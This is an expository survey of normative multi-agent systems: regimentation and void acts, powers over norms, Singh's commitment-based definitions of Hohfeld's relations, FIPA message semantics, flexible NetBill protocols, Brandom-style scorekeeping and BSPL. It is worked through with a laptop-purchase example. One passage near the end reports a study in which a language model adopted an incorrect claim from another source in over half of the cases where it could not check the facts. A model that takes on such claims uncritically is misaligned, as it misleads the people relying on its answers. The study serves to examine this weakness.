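The Causal Calculator's search was too slow to use while a marketplace is running, mainly because the program has to recompile the rules when agents join or leave. The event calculus version was fast enough to report current powers and duties during a run. It also handled more agents and rounds better, though the three researchers had not systematically tested how far the Causal Calculator's searches could scale.

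### Blocked messages and void acts

Designers of electronic institutions deal with Explorer 1's late bid differently. An electronic institution divides an activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment at an auction house, and specifies what agents in each role can say in each scene. ISLANDER, the fully regimented tool described earlier, blocks any bid that the scene does not allow, so the cartographer would not learn that Explorer 1 had tried to bid.

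Alechina and colleagues also describe InstAL, an institution-based system that works differently. It takes counts-as from Jones and Sergot. One set of its rules specifies which institutional events an observed action generates, and another specifies which facts those events start or end. Agents can break a norm in InstAL, and the system then registers a violation.

Artikis and colleagues count two measures as regimentation. The designers of an automated auction can disable the transmission of forbidden bids, which removes an agent's ability to send them. Or they can change the definition of a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect, which removes the agent's power to make such bids but leaves it able to send the message.

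The choice also determines who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose again that E has told P to spend no more than $1,000 and P orders M's laptop for $1,200:

- If G's software stops the message, M never sees an order.
- If G's rules make any order above a buyer's limit void, M sees an order that binds nobody. M may already have packed the laptop or turned another customer away.
- If the order is valid but forbidden, E owes M $1,200 and can take the matter up with P's developer.

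A void order is therefore fair to M only if M can check the limit before relying on the order. Voiding also works only on effects that the rules create. G can declare that a click was never an order, but its rules can't bring back a laptop that has left the warehouse. Physical acts can only be prevented or sanctioned, and Artikis and colleagues think opportunities for effective prevention are usually very limited.

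If a merchant's clock is wrong and the software blocks a bid that arrived in time, there may be nothing for anyone to dispute. If the software instead receives the bid and treats it as invalid, there is evidence that somebody can review.

### Powers over norms and over other powers

So far, the rules have stayed the same while agents gained and lost powers under them. But E may want its office manager to be able to change P's spending limit, and its purchasing director to decide who the office manager is. In *A Model of Normative Power* (2010), Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles gave a syntax and semantics for powers that let agents in certain roles create, modify or delete norms. They then extended the model to powers that change other powers.

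Applied to E, such a chain might look like this:

1. E's board gives the purchasing director the power to appoint office managers.
2. The director appoints an office manager, who thereby gains the power to set limits for buying agents.
3. The office manager sets P's limit at $1,000.

The board's power must also have come from somewhere, and if every power had to be conferred by using an earlier one, nobody could ever hold any. A specification avoids this by assigning some powers at the start. In the contract-net run, the cartographer starts with the power to call for bids, which no agent gave it.

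The chain could also continue forever in the other direction, with each agent passing on a power to pass on powers and nobody ever setting a limit for P. A simple remedy is to give ordinary norms rank 0 and every power a rank one higher than whatever it can change. The office manager's power then has rank 1, the director's rank 2 and the board's rank 3. Each grant produces something of lower rank, so a chain that starts from the board reaches an ordinary norm in at most three steps.

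With this ranking, no power can change itself or a power above it, and nobody inside the system can change the highest-ranking powers. In Hohfeld's terms, the holders of those highest powers have an immunity. This may suit a firm's software, where E's board can always ask a programmer to rewrite the rules. It suits constitutions less well, because many contain an amendment procedure that can be used to change itself. A system that allows this needs some other limit, such as a fixed delay before each amendment takes effect, so that changes at least happen one after another.

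### Allowed or enabled

Giovanni Sileno, Matteo Pascucci and Réka Markovich point out in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that formal work on normative systems has traditionally concentrated on what agents must and may do, and much less on their powers. They compare a normative system to an agent that hands out abilities to get its directives fulfilled, which makes powers a means of achieving what duties and permissions demand. For example, a system that directs buyers to pay can also give merchants the power to suspend a buyer who does not.

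The NetBill consumer with €30 is a hard case for this comparison. If a system grants powers to promote what it requires, it seems odd that its rules enable the consumer to make a contract they forbid. This is less odd given that merchants can't see the consumer's balance. The power lets them rely on an acceptance anyway, and the prohibition is directed at the consumer, who can see the balance.

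## Rights and powers defined from commitments, 1999

Jones and Sergot explained power in terms of which acts count as other acts, and kept it separate from what agents owe. In his 1999 paper, Singh instead treated social commitment as the one basic relation and tried to define the other relations from it, including Hohfeld's. If this works, a marketplace needs to record only who has committed to whom, and can derive everyone's claims, liberties, powers and immunities from that record.

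### A relation with four places

Singh writes a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p)

where x is the debtor, y the creditor, G the context and p the discharge condition, which is what x has committed to. After the click, E's debt is C(E, M, G, p), where G is the marketplace and p is "M has received $1,200 within seven days".

The discharge condition is a state of affairs, not an action. If E's parent company sends the money, E's debt is discharged even though E did nothing. A creditor who cares who brings that state about has to include this in the condition. The parties' opinions, too, matter only if the condition mentions them. Singh contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, M could commit to delivering a laptop that works or one that E believes works.

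The context is a group that contains the debtor and the creditor. Singh treats groups as agents, so a group can have its own commitments and be the creditor of its members' commitments.

### Six operations

| Operation | Who may perform it | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor, typically by taking on a role or following a policy | P's click puts E in debt under G's first rule. |
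| Discharge | Nobody separately, since bringing about the condition is enough | The $1,200 reaches M. |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's policy allows it | E backs out of the purchase. |
| Release | The creditor or the group | M tells E to forget the bill. |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | A leasing company takes over E's debt. |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorized, or the group | M sells the debt to a bank. |

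The leasing company and the bank must belong to G too, because delegating and assigning leave the context unchanged. Agents can perform every operation just by saying so, except discharge, which here requires E to actually pay M.

In his retrospective, Singh explains that one agent's message can bind another if the debtor has already sent a message that makes this possible. P can therefore create a commitment for E, because E sent such a message when it registered its account. M has no such basis for declaring that E owes it money. In his course slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) uses the word "Delusional!" to dismiss a creditor's attempt to create the debtor's commitment.

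A cancellation policy can let the debtor cancel freely, forbid cancellation, or allow it under some condition. In one of Singh's examples, cancelling one commitment depends on cancelling another. On G, such a policy could let E cancel its payment only if M has cancelled the delivery.

A policy can also specify what a debtor owes after cancelling, which is how Singh hopes to avoid the contrary-to-duty paradoxes. Suppose G has a policy that a merchant who cancels a delivery thereby commits to sending the buyer a notice. When M cancels, its commitment to deliver ends and its commitment to send a notice begins, so the two never conflict. But this policy does not apply if M neither delivers nor cancels, so G would need another one for missed deadlines.

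Delegation is the least satisfactory of the six. The new debtor performs it, so E can't force its debt on the leasing company. But M has no say, so a solvent firm could hand its debt to an insolvent one. Contract law generally requires the creditor's consent to such a swap, and G could adopt a policy that requires it too. In Singh's later versions the old debtor delegates, and the 2025 slides add that the old debtor may remain responsible alongside the new one. This would protect M, though the slides do not mention the leasing company's agreement.

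### Commitments about commitments

A discharge condition can itself refer to commitments, so Singh gives each commitment an order. A commitment has order 0 if its condition mentions no other commitment. Otherwise its order is one higher than the highest order its condition mentions. For example:

- **Order 0:** E commits to M that M will receive $1,200.
- **Order 1:** M commits to G to release any buyer who returns a laptop within 14 days.
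- **Order 2:** G commits to M to end M's returns commitment if M stops selling laptops.

Singh uses the term "metacommitments" for commitments of order 1 or higher. He identifies a society's norms with its metacommitments because they create the structure in which members deal with each other. As members act, the metacommitments generate lower-order commitments, such as E's debt.

Not every commitment arises from a norm, however. Singh imagines an altruistic agent that commits to whatever anybody asks of it. This is only a personal policy, and the agent wrongs nobody by dropping it. If the agent takes on a role that requires altruism, it owes the policy to the group, and the policy becomes a norm. (Singh's formula for the personal policy includes a commitment to every other member, which contradicts his explanation. Removing that outer commitment fixes it.)

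A society can't establish all its norms by exchanging messages, because messages depend on norms for their meaning. Singh therefore allows implicit commitments, which no member represents or needs to express, such as the commitment not to push into a queue at a bus stop. He is willing to call these common knowledge, despite his objections to mutual belief, because they are present from the start and no message has to create them.

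Identifying norms with metacommitments leaves out some obvious norms. A ban on selling stolen laptops mentions no commitment, so it has order 0. Singh's own definition of a taboo also requires order 0, which would mean that a taboo is not a norm. His identification works better for norms that govern how members make and change commitments.

### Pledge, ought, taboo and convention

Singh defines several familiar notions by restricting the general form:

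| Notion | Commitment | Explicit or implicit | Order | Can the debtor cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | C(x, y, G, p) | explicit | any | generally yes |
| Ought | C(x, G, G, p) | either | any | no |
| Taboo against p | C(x, G, G, ¬p) for every member x | implicit | 0 | no |
| Convention | C(x, G, G, p) for every member x | implicit | 1 or higher | no |

Suppose Andy damages Singh's car in a car park. If he had borrowed the car, he may have pledged to repair any damage. If not, he may follow a convention that people repair what they damage. In a society without this convention, he may still have a personal policy of repairing what he damages.

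In the last three rows, the group is both creditor and context. So if M ought not to block registered buyers, it owes this to G, and it wrongs G if it blocks P. E has a claim of its own only if M has a separate commitment to E.

The definition of "ought" always refers to a group. Singh shows how to recover the traditional "ought" of deontic logic, which refers to no group, by saying that x ought to do p if x belongs to some group in which it ought to. He disapproves of this version, which can give an agent conflicting duties. Suppose G requires merchants to deliver on Sundays, while M's trade association forbids it. M's duty is clear relative to each group, but without the groups, M both ought to deliver on Sundays and ought not to, which standard deontic logic rules out. The traditional "ought" also has no creditor or context that could release M from it.

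Singh says that a group may expel members who break a taboo. An agent can therefore violate even a commitment that it cannot cancel, which contradicts his later argument about regimentation.

The requirement that taboos be implicit is harder to accept. Under this definition, a taboo stops being one when members discuss it, because discussing it makes it explicit. But incest remains taboo even where a ban on it has been published. Singh admits that the line between implicit and explicit commitments is fine. The formula for convention also mistakenly requires a single commitment with every member as its debtor, whereas the formula for taboo gives each member its own commitment.

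Singh can also describe agents that give up a joint task only together. In a collective commitment, each member commits to the group and may cancel only when the members mutually believe that the task is impossible. If messages are lost, as with the two drivers, that belief might never form, and then nobody could cancel.

### Hohfeld's relations

Singh then defines Hohfeld's relations. In these definitions, G is normally a whole society or a legal unit such as a city, r is an operation on a commitment in which y is the debtor or creditor, and ⇒ means "necessarily, if … then".

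| Relation | Definition as printed | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Claim(x, y, p) | C(y, x, G, p) | y has committed to x that p will hold. |
| Liberty(x, y, p) | ¬Claim(y, x, ¬p) | x has not committed to y that p will not hold. |
| Power(x, y, r) | C(G, x, G, request(x, G, r) ⇒ perform(G, r)) | The group has committed to x to perform r whenever x asks. |
| Immunity(x, y, p) | ¬Power(x, y, ¬p) | x lacks a certain power over y. |

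The definition of claim fits the laptop case, since M's claim to $1,200 is E's commitment seen from M's side. It would be better if it also named the group, G, on the left-hand side. A gambler may owe a debt under his club's rules that his country's courts will not enforce. With G included, the creditor can have a claim in the club but not in the country. Markovich's definition relies on a court, so it covers only claims in the country.

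The definition of liberty includes the inner "not" that Hohfeld's scheme requires. It also defines liberty towards a particular agent, so P's $1,000 limit removes its liberty towards E but not towards M.

A bare liberty exists wherever there is no commitment to the contrary, so E's silence gives P the same liberty as E's express permission. Singh distinguishes silence from permission elsewhere in the paper, where an agent that expressly permits something either releases an earlier commitment or commits to allowing it. When E tells P that it may buy a laptop, P therefore gains a claim against E as well as a liberty.

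Singh also links strong permission to immunity. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin had distinguished lifting a prohibition from issuing a permissive norm. Singh suggests that lifting a prohibition grants a liberty, while issuing a permissive norm grants an immunity. This is plausible if the immunity holds only against particular parties. If E's board permits P to buy laptops, the office manager may be unable to forbid it, but the board can still withdraw the permission.

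### Correcting the formula for immunity

Singh describes an immunity as freedom from another agent's power. He adds that power and immunity, like claim and liberty, are duals with the agents' roles reversed. However, the printed formula for immunity keeps x and y in the same order.

The difference matters when M tries to raise the price of a confirmed order to $1,300. E's immunity should mean that M has no power to change E's debt. With E as x and M as y, the printed formula makes it mean that E has no power over M, which is a disability of E's and doesn't protect E. Worse, if G gave buyers a power to reduce the price after a late delivery, the formula would imply that E had lost its immunity on the price, although M still couldn't change it.

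Huhns and Singh, in *Agent Jurisprudence*, an earlier magazine column, give an example with the roles the right way round. Bob owns some files, and Alice lacks the power to take away his privilege of reading them. Bob therefore has an immunity, and Alice has the matching disability. The corrected definition is

Immunity(x, y, r) ↔ ¬Power(y, x, r)

This version also drops the inner "not", which Singh seems to have carried over from the formula for liberty. The third place in Power holds an operation, such as releasing a debtor, and his notation has no way to negate an operation.

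Even the corrected immunity gives E limited protection. By the definition of power, E is immune to M's repricing as long as G has not committed to M to reprice on request. G could still reprice at M's request as a favour. To rule this out, G would have to commit to E not to change the price.

### Is power a promise by the group?

Singh defines P's power to put E in debt as G's commitment to P to create the debt if P asks. G is the debtor of this commitment and, like any debtor, can break it.

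Suppose P clicks "confirm" at noon. The message reaches G, but a fault stops G's software from acting on it, and at one o'clock M sells the laptop to somebody else. If the click counts as an order, then from noon E owed M $1,200 and M owed E a laptop, and G's records are wrong. In the programs that Artikis and colleagues wrote, an agent that uses a power likewise changes the institutional facts without waiting for approval. On a literal reading of Singh's definition, however, G has broken its commitment to P, but E and M owe each other nothing, so M was free to sell.

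The literal reading also leaves P with a poor remedy. The context settles disputes about a commitment, and here G is both the context and the debtor, so if G refuses P's request, P can appeal only to G.

Some institutions work as the definition describes. Where land changes hands only when a registry records the sale, a buyer with the correct papers can demand that the registrar record it, but does not own the land until the registrar does so. The definition is less suited to a raised hand at an auction or to Hohfeld's letter of acceptance, because these take effect without any action by an official.

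It also omits powers that Singh's operations confer. M can release E from its debt just by saying so. This ability to change E's position is a power in Hohfeld's sense, even though M does not ask G to do anything.

Singh's best reply is that G is the group whose norms give every commitment its force. If those norms make P's click sufficient, G creates the debt through the click, without first receiving a request and deciding what to do. Singh already describes discharge this way, since the act that satisfies a commitment also generates its discharge. On this reading, E owes the money from noon, and the fault affects only the records.

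This reply fits Singh's view that the group has the primary power to change its members' relations, and that the members' powers derive from the group's. It explains why P can lose its power when G changes its rules. But it also means that commitment cannot be the only basic relation. The definition explains P's power by what G will do for P, and assumes that G can create a debt by performing an operation. Defining G's power as another commitment to perform an operation would raise the same question about that operation.

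The reply also brings back the counts-as rule, because P's request now counts as G's act, and this makes the commitment almost redundant. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh 2008) includes a postulate that excludes vacuous commitments. If u follows logically from r, nobody can have a commitment to bring about u if r holds, because it would not constrain the debtor. If G's rules are part of the logic, P's request entails G's performance and so never fails. G would therefore have no commitment to perform, and by the 1999 definition P would have no power.

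It is better to use both ideas for different purposes. A counts-as rule can determine when E's debt begins, while G's commitments determine what G owes to those who rely on the rule. G might commit to keeping accurate records, suspending buyers who do not pay, and giving notice before changing the rule. Singh's 2025 slides are compatible with this division, since they list power as a separate type of norm alongside commitment, authorization and prohibition, and describe the party that confers a power as accountable to the party that receives it.

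### Missing semantics and strength

Singh stated constraints on his operators in 1999 but left their formal semantics to future research. He also simplified the formulas by omitting time, so they cannot distinguish a debt that begins at noon from one that begins an hour later.

In 2008, Singh acknowledged that commitments still had no adequate semantics and supplied one. For each moment, debtor and creditor, a model specifies the set of conditions the debtor has committed to bring about, and a commitment holds if its condition is in that set. Restrictions on these sets yield principles of reasoning, such as that nobody can commit to a contradiction. But the semantics omits the context and the operations, and Singh's definition of power depends on both, so power still had no formal meaning.

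The 1999 paper also did not provide a measure of a commitment's strength, which Singh thought agents might need when commitments conflict. If M has promised its last laptop to both E and another buyer, it must break one promise. The notation can record both promises, but M cannot use it to decide which to keep.

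## Commitments and entitlements in communication, from 1998

The parties on G deal with each other by sending messages, so G can only record their commitments if it knows what each message means. Early standards defined a message by what its sender believed and intended. The best known is a library of message types such as "inform", "request" and "agree", from FIPA (2002), a standards body for software agents. When agent i informs agent j that φ, the definition has two parts:

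- **Precondition:** Bᵢ φ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ)
- **Intended effect:** Bⱼ φ

Bᵢ φ means i believes φ. Bifⱼ φ means j already has a belief about whether φ is true, and Uifⱼ φ means j leans one way without being sure. So i may inform j of φ only if i believes φ and does not think j already has a view on it. FIPA does not guarantee that j will come to believe φ, because j may not trust i.

Both halves of the precondition cause problems in a marketplace. A merchant that ends a negotiation by repeating "so the price is $1,200" violates the second half, because it knows that the buyer already knows the price. A merchant that bluffs violates the first half, and FIPA's standard does not cover insincere agents.

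The standard also reduces promises to reports. It defines "agree" as informing the other agent that one intends to do something. If M agrees to deliver, E learns of M's intention, but the definition gives E no claim to a laptop.

In 1998, when FIPA's standard was still a draft, Singh objected that nobody could test whether an agent complied with it. Suppose M tells P that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, and G's operator suspects that M did not believe this. M's program may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief, or it may have a data structure labelled "beliefs" that the rest of the program ignores, so in practice M complies if its programmer says it does. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, a proposal for communication between people's personal agents, calls this the fatal flaw of the early standards, though Liu also blames their heavy infrastructure and poor fit with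 the web.

The objection applies when strangers have to judge whether an agent used a message correctly. A designer can still use beliefs and intentions to build the agent.

### What a message commits its sender to

Singh's alternative was to define a message by the commitments it creates. An offer, for example, commits the merchant to deliver if the buyer pays. This requires a conditional commitment, written

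C(x, y, r, u)

where x is the debtor, y the creditor, r the antecedent and u the consequent. (The context, G, is left out here to keep the formulas short.) An unconditional commitment is the special case in which r is simply "true".

Singh stresses that this "if" is stronger than the one in elementary logic, where a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. With the weaker "if", the statement "if E pays, M will owe E a yacht" would be true as long as E had not paid, even if M had never offered a yacht.

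A conditional commitment can be in four states:

- **Created:** the debtor has sent a message with this meaning.
- **Detached:** the antecedent has come true, so the debtor now owes the consequent outright.
- **Discharged:** the consequent has come true.
- **Violated:** the antecedent has come true but the consequent has failed to.

Suppose M offers to deliver a laptop within three days of receiving $1,200, and P's acceptance commits E to pay within seven days.

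| Day | Event | M's commitment to deliver | E's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | M sends the offer | created | none |
| Tuesday | P accepts | created | created and, having no condition, detached at once |
| Wednesday | P pays | detached | discharged |
| Saturday | The three days end with no laptop | violated | discharged |

The operator can fill in this table without knowing what M believed or intended. It does need evidence of each event, and a courier's receipt is harder to check than a payment through G's own system. It also needs the deadline, because if M had committed to deliver "at some time", M could always claim that the laptop was on its way.

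An agent complies if, by the end of each exchange, it has discharged every detached commitment of which it is the debtor. It can also discharge a commitment before the antecedent comes true. If M had delivered on Tuesday, it would have discharged its commitment before E's payment could detach it, and E would still have owed $1,200.

Singh holds that an offer means the same thing however a programmer represents it. He reports that some people worry that modelling an offer as a commitment creates a legal liability the same message would not otherwise carry, and he finds this worry absurd.

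### Skipping and reordering steps

Singh's test for compliance depends on which commitments an agent still has to meet at the end, so it does not fix the order of messages. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, used NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, to show what this allows. In the standard version, the customer requests a quote, receives it and accepts it. The merchant sends the goods in encrypted form, and the customer replies with a payment order. The merchant passes this to a trusted server, which transfers the money and returns a receipt containing the key. The merchant then forwards the receipt to the customer.

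Programmers usually specify a protocol between a merchant and a customer as a finite state machine, which permits only the sequences of messages it lists. The merchant would not be able to advertise by sending a quote nobody requested, and a customer in a hurry would not be able to accept without asking the price.

Yolum and Singh instead attach commitments to the messages. They write CC(x, y, p, q) for a conditional commitment and C(x, y, q) for an outright one, and use two rules in the event calculus:

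1. If p comes true, the conditional commitment ends and C(x, y, q) begins.
2. If q comes true first, the conditional commitment ends and nothing replaces it.

An exchange is complete when nobody has an outright commitment left. Suppose that accepting commits the customer to pay if the goods arrive, and that sending the goods commits the merchant to send the receipt if the customer pays. Here are five possible exchanges:

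| Messages, in order | Outright commitments left | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, goods, payment, receipt | none | yes |
| Goods, payment, receipt | none | yes |
| Goods | none | yes |
| Acceptance, goods | the customer must pay | no |
| Goods, payment | the merchant must send the receipt | no |

The third exchange is a free trial that the customer does not take up. The merchant still has a conditional commitment to send the receipt on payment, but the customer owes nothing. In the fourth exchange, the same goods arrive after the customer has accepted, so the customer has to pay.

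The first rule applies only when p becomes true while the conditional commitment is in force. If the customer tries the software first and accepts afterwards, the goods have already arrived when the commitment begins, so the rule never applies and the customer's commitment to pay stays conditional. A designer has to add a separate rule for this case.

An agent can use a planning program to find a sequence of messages that leads from the current situation to a complete exchange. If the agent cannot reason logically, its designer can compile the commitments into a finite state machine that includes the shortcuts. *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, the longer version of this work by Yolum and Singh, also covers lasting commitments, such as a merchant's promise to honour all returns. Accepting one return does not discharge that promise, so the test for whether an exchange is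 complete has to exclude it.

NetBill's fixed order protects the parties, and flexibility can remove this protection. Under the fixed order, the customer pays only after receiving the encrypted goods and can use them only after paying. A customer who pays before receiving anything still complies, but has only the merchant's commitment to rely on. Yolum and Singh accept this risk because assuming that everyone is untrustworthy wastes effort where trust exists. Each agent must therefore judge whether a permitted shortcut is safe.

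### Commitments as objects in a program

In papers from 2002 and 2003, Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti put commitments into a form closer to ordinary programming by representing each one as an object, a record with its own data and operations. The object stores the debtor, creditor, content, conditions and current state, and the program updates the state as events occur.

Their main addition is an "unset" state for commitments that one agent has proposed for another. If E asks M to deliver a laptop, the request creates an unset commitment with M as debtor. M can refuse, which cancels the commitment, or accept, which makes it pending. A pending commitment becomes active when its conditions hold, and is finally fulfilled or violated.

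This gives requests a meaning without letting E bind M, since an unset commitment obliges nobody. It also defines the status of the period before the other party replies. Singh had complained that Castelfranchi's account left that status undefined.

Rodger Kibble notes in his 2005 paper in the AISB proceedings that Singh lets the debtor cancel a commitment, while Fornara and Colombetti give that power to the creditor. If M regrets a sale, it can cancel under Singh's rules and face whatever penalty G imposes, but under Fornara and Colombetti's rules it has to ask E to cancel.

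### Bringing something about and standing by a claim

When M tells P that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, it makes what Singh calls a dialectical commitment, in which the debtor commits to something being true. A promise to install the memory would be a practical commitment, which is a commitment to bring something about. Practical commitments concern the present or future, but dialectical commitments can also concern the past, as when M claims that a workshop serviced the laptop last year.

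Singh credits Castelfranchi with the clearest account of this distinction, and revived it in 2008 together with his formal semantics. The two kinds must stay separate because the same sentence can fall under one and not the other. M may promise to upgrade a laptop to 16 gigabytes without claiming that it has 16 now. They also end differently. M's practical commitment to deliver ends once the laptop arrives, but M's commitment to its claim about the memory does not end just because the claim is true.

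Dialectical commitments differ from beliefs because an agent can stake a claim it does not believe. Singh's 1999 definition of "inform" includes belief, but as one of three things the speaker publicly commits to: that p is true, that it believes p, and that it has reason to know p.

The same idea explains how a message gets its meaning. In Singh's account, if merchants and customers on G treat a quote as an offer, each of them has a dialectical commitment to that convention. They may also have a practical commitment to act on it.

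Kibble objects that a commitment "that p" does not specify what the speaker has to do. M knows how to keep a commitment to deliver, but it is less clear how to keep a commitment that the laptop has 16 gigabytes. His answer is that the speaker undertakes to defend the claim if someone challenges it. In Singh's notation, M's statement to E then creates

C(M, E, E challenges the claim, M justifies it)

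which is a conditional practical commitment. M violates it by failing to give a reason when asked, even if the laptop does have 16 gigabytes.

### Brandom's account of assertion

Kibble took this idea from Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment to it and claims to be entitled to it. Listeners usually grant the entitlement, and the speaker has to give reasons only if someone challenges it. Listeners who accept the claim may repeat it, and can answer a challenge by referring back to the original speaker.

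An agent can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. A merchant that lists the same laptop with 16 gigabytes on one page and 8 on another is committed to both claims but cannot be entitled to both.

A commitment also entails others. Someone who calls an animal a Jack Russell terrier is committed to its being a dog, because speakers of the language treat that inference as correct. Brandom takes such inferences to be more basic than the rules of formal logic, which only make them explicit.

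Each participant keeps score of what everyone has committed to and is entitled to. In the dialogue scored below, M and P make five claims between them:

- **Sixteen:** this laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory.
- **Model:** the maker sells this model with 8.
- **Upgrade:** a workshop added 8 more to this one.
- **Software:** this laptop can run E's design program, which needs 12.
- **Eight:** this laptop has only 8.

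The scorekeeper is G's operator, who trusts both parties equally.

| Move | M has committed to | M is entitled to | P has committed to | P is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M asserts Sixteen | Sixteen | Sixteen | nothing | nothing |
| 2. P challenges it by asserting Model | Sixteen | nothing | Model | Model |
| 3. M grants Model and asserts Upgrade | Sixteen, Model, Upgrade | Sixteen, Model, Upgrade | Model | Model |
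| 4. P infers Software from Sixteen | Sixteen, Model, Upgrade | Sixteen, Model, Upgrade | Model, Sixteen, Software | Model, Sixteen, Software |
| 5. M takes back Sixteen and Upgrade, and asserts Eight | Model, Eight | Model, Eight | Model, Sixteen, Software | Model |

At move 2, M keeps its commitment but has to regain its entitlement, which it does at move 3. At move 4, P uses Sixteen as a premise and so commits itself to that claim too, although P's only ground for the claim is that M said it.

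M's retraction at move 5 removes that ground, so P loses its entitlement to two of its three claims even though it has said nothing new. If E now asks whether the laptop will run the design program, P must find another reason or take its answer back. P can still correctly report that M said the laptop had 16 gigabytes.

### Building agents that keep score

Kibble proposed that software agents keep scores of this kind. Each agent has four lists for every participant: the commitments the participant acknowledges, the commitments the agent attributes to the participant, the entitlements the participant claims, and the entitlements the agent grants the participant.

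He describes two regimes. Under the sceptical one, which the table follows, agents commit themselves only to claims that they endorse or use as premises. Under "default and challenge", an agent also commits itself to whatever another agent tells it directly, unless it objects at its next opportunity. Under that regime, P would have committed itself to Upgrade at move 4, because it did not object to the claim.

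A scorekeeper grants a speaker entitlement to a new claim unless:

1. the claim is incompatible with what the speaker is already entitled to,
2. it is incompatible with what the scorekeeper itself acknowledges, or
3. an agent of higher standing opposes it.

An agent's standing depends on whether others trust it or recognise its authority, as a court recognises a forensic scientist's.

The second condition lets scores differ between scorekeepers. A scorekeeper that already accepts Eight will deny M entitlement to Sixteen at move 1, while another grants it. Kibble prefers this to the single public record of commitments that most researchers had assumed. Separate scores are realistic for a conversation, but whoever settles a dispute in a marketplace must still decide whose score counts.

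Kibble contrasts scorekeeping with models based on belief. In standard logics of belief, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including theorems that nobody has proved. In scorekeeping, listeners can hold a speaker to the consequences of its claims without assuming that it has noticed them. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent with two incompatible beliefs would believe everything. On Brandom's account, a speaker who makes two incompatible claims puts its entitlement to them in question, but does not commit itself to everything else.

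Kibble's third argument concerns autonomy. Michael Wooldridge had pointed out that if agents fully control their own beliefs, no message can make them believe anything. He therefore defined "inform" as an attempt to make the hearers believe p which, even if it fails, makes them mutually believe that the speaker intends this. Kibble replies that a message can't make autonomous hearers form this mutual belief either, since that is also a change in their beliefs. The definition works only if the hearers follow a norm about how to take what others say, so communication depends on norms anyway.

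Kibble's own account produces an endless series too. When M makes a claim to P and E, P is committed to M's having made it, E is committed to P's being committed to that, and so on. He argues that the series is harmless because commitments are social statuses, which nobody has to store. That is a fair reply, and his rules record only the first level.

Other difficulties are harder to answer:

- **Consequences.** A claim has too many consequences to list, so Kibble's rules require any consequence that a scorekeeper adds to follow from the speaker's claims, but do not specify which to add. Two scorekeepers can apply them correctly and reach different scores.
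- **Retraction.** The rules do not cover move 5. If an agent has asserted p and "if p then q", and then takes back q, it must also give up one of the other two, but nothing determines which.
- **Entitlement.** Kibble did not formalise how entitlement to one claim supports entitlement to another, as at move 4.
- **Sanctions.** People defend their claims partly to avoid ridicule or exclusion, which have no intrinsic effect on a program.

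The "default and challenge" regime also depends on whether listeners can recognise a false claim. Liu tested one language model on 53 questions in 1,908 trials, some of which began with an incorrect claim from another source. The model adopted the incorrect claim in 4.2% of cases when it could check the facts fully, and in 54.2% when it could not. Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. They are still a reason not to treat a software agent's silence as considered agreement.

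### When the parties' records disagree

An agent can keep score only of the messages it has seen, and two agents may see them in different orders. Suppose M offers E its last laptop, then sends a withdrawal. P pays before the withdrawal arrives, so the two messages cross.

| | M's record | P's record |
|---|---|---|
| First | offer | offer |
| Second | withdrawal | payment |
| Third | payment | withdrawal |
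| Conclusion | M withdrew in time and owes only a refund | E paid in time and M owes a laptop |

Both records are complete and accurate, and each agent has reasoned correctly from its own.

Amit Chopra and Singh studied this problem as commitment alignment. Two parties are aligned if, once all messages have arrived, the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor thinks it has. The debtor may also recognise commitments that the creditor does not. If M thinks it owes E a laptop that E no longer expects, M may waste a delivery, but E has no unmet claim.

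G could impose a single order on all messages by passing them through its own server. Parties that deal with each other directly have no such server. They could acknowledge every message before continuing, but this is slow, and whoever sends the last acknowledgement cannot be sure it arrived, as with the two drivers.

In 2011 Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which controls what agents know when they send a message and ignores the order in which messages arrive. For each message, the designer lists the information that the sender must already have and the information that the sender settles by sending it. Each item can have only one value in any transaction, and an agent may not settle an item whose value it already knows. Written this way, the example looks like this:

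| Message | Sender | What the sender must know | What the sender settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | M | nothing | order number, item, price |
| Payment | P | order number, item, price | outcome |
| Withdrawal | M | order number, item, price | outcome |

M and P can each settle the outcome before hearing from the other, which would give the outcome two values. A program can find this fault before any agent uses the specification.

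The designer could repair the protocol by letting only P settle the outcome. M could then ask to withdraw its offer, but P would decide. This removes the conflict by taking away M's power to withdraw, and M may want an expiry date on its offers in return. The designer must then decide whether P has to send its payment by that date or M has to receive it by then. The same question arose with Hohfeld's letter of acceptance, where posting the letter was enough.

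Later work, including Cupid, a language Chopra and Singh published in 2015, defines commitments over records of this kind. An offer creates M's commitment, a payment with the same order number detaches it, and a delivery within three days of the payment discharges it. Each agent applies the definition to its own record. Since no two messages can give the same item different values, agents that have received the same messages reach the same conclusion, even if the messages arrived in a different order.

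They can still disagree while a message is on its way. This disagreement matters most for violations, because an agent infers them from the absence of a message. If M's delivery notice is late, P may conclude that M has broken its commitment and have to correct that conclusion when the notice arrives. If the notice never arrives, P cannot learn by waiting whether M kept its commitment.

Liu calls commitments layered over information protocols the current flagship of this line of research, but objects that the commitments are still between agents, which may exist only briefly. Liu's alternative attaches them to the people the agents act for. Each person has a lasting ledger, both parties must sign any judgement that changes the state of a commitment, and any disagreement they cannot resolve is recorded. So far Liu has implemented only the part that coordinates one person's agents. If M and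 E recorded different views of the crossed messages, somebody would still have to decide between them, the task Singh gave to the context.

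## Norms as working specifications for organisations, from 2009

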